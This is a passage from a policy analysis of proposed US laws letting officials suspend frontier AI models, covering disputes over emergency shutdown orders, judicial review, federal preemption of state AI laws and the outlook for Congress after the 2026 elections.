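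The sharpest dispute is over delay. Mowshowitz argues that officials must be able to take a model down first and argue later, because some mistakes with frontier AI cannot be undone. He accepts that officials could abuse the power, but he would rather have a formal version that a company can quickly challenge than the improvised one used on Fable 5. Nathan Calvin of Encode adds that Anthropic's draft would have the court weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it online. Cimino answers that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, although he agreed that the standard "can't be so high that the power never gets used".

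In June, officials acted within a day on thin evidence, which supports Anthropic's wish for a judge. But a judge who refused the order on 12 June would have been relying on the same evidence, and might have been wrong if the jailbreak had turned out to be worse. The FRONTIER Act's approach of suspending first and holding a hearing afterwards seems better for a real emergency, but the first independent review comes too late. Letting a judge review a provisional order within a few days, as the Kill Switch Act in effect does, would fix most of that problem without delaying the order.

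### State law

Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to a Roll Call (2026) story carried by ArcaMax. In the same story, Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called this a "generational mistake" that would turn the current floor for state laws "into a federal ceiling". The FRONTIER Act overrides a narrower set of laws, but its override has no end date.

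States would keep their laws on child protection, consumer fraud and the use of AI by businesses. They would lose the power to write new duties for developers, but their attorneys general could sue to enforce the federal ones. In a statement published by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, a supporter welcomes uniform standards in place of a "fifty-state patchwork". Giving up new state duties for uniform federal standards is reasonable if the federal law is strong and officials enforce it. If the Commerce Department preferred private deals with developers, it could leave the federal rules unused, and the states could not replace them with their own.

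Anthropic wrote in June that any federal override of state law should be "surgical" and leave the states everything outside the specific functions of the federal law. Its October draft went further and would have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. After the criticism, Cimino promised to revise the language and said states should keep a role in regulating whether a developer can shut a model down.

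### Congress after the elections

None of these proposals is law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee and also referred to the science committee. Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, so supporters will have to reintroduce them.

The new majority is likely to be more interested. Before the election, House Democrats were preparing a select committee on AI with subpoena power, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Lieu was one of the two members leading the effort. Such a committee could demand the assessment that Kessler said was the basis for the June order, which would help Congress decide how much proof to require next time.

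Republican Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill on advanced AI when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to a Punchbowl report relayed by Newsquawk. Anthropic wanted mandatory public disclosure of risks and objected to giving Commerce an "ongoing injunction power". The report relies on unnamed sources, but the objection fits the company's October draft, in which a court makes the decision.

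Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) said after the elections that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, but that it would still need Trump's signature. By signing a bill like the FRONTIER Act, he would give up part of the export-control power that Lutnick used in June. In return, his administration would get a clear legal power to suspend a model just as fast, with no judge able to review the facts for up to 45 days. Officials who care mainly about speed might accept that trade, but those who value the freedom to negotiate privately with each company would lose more.
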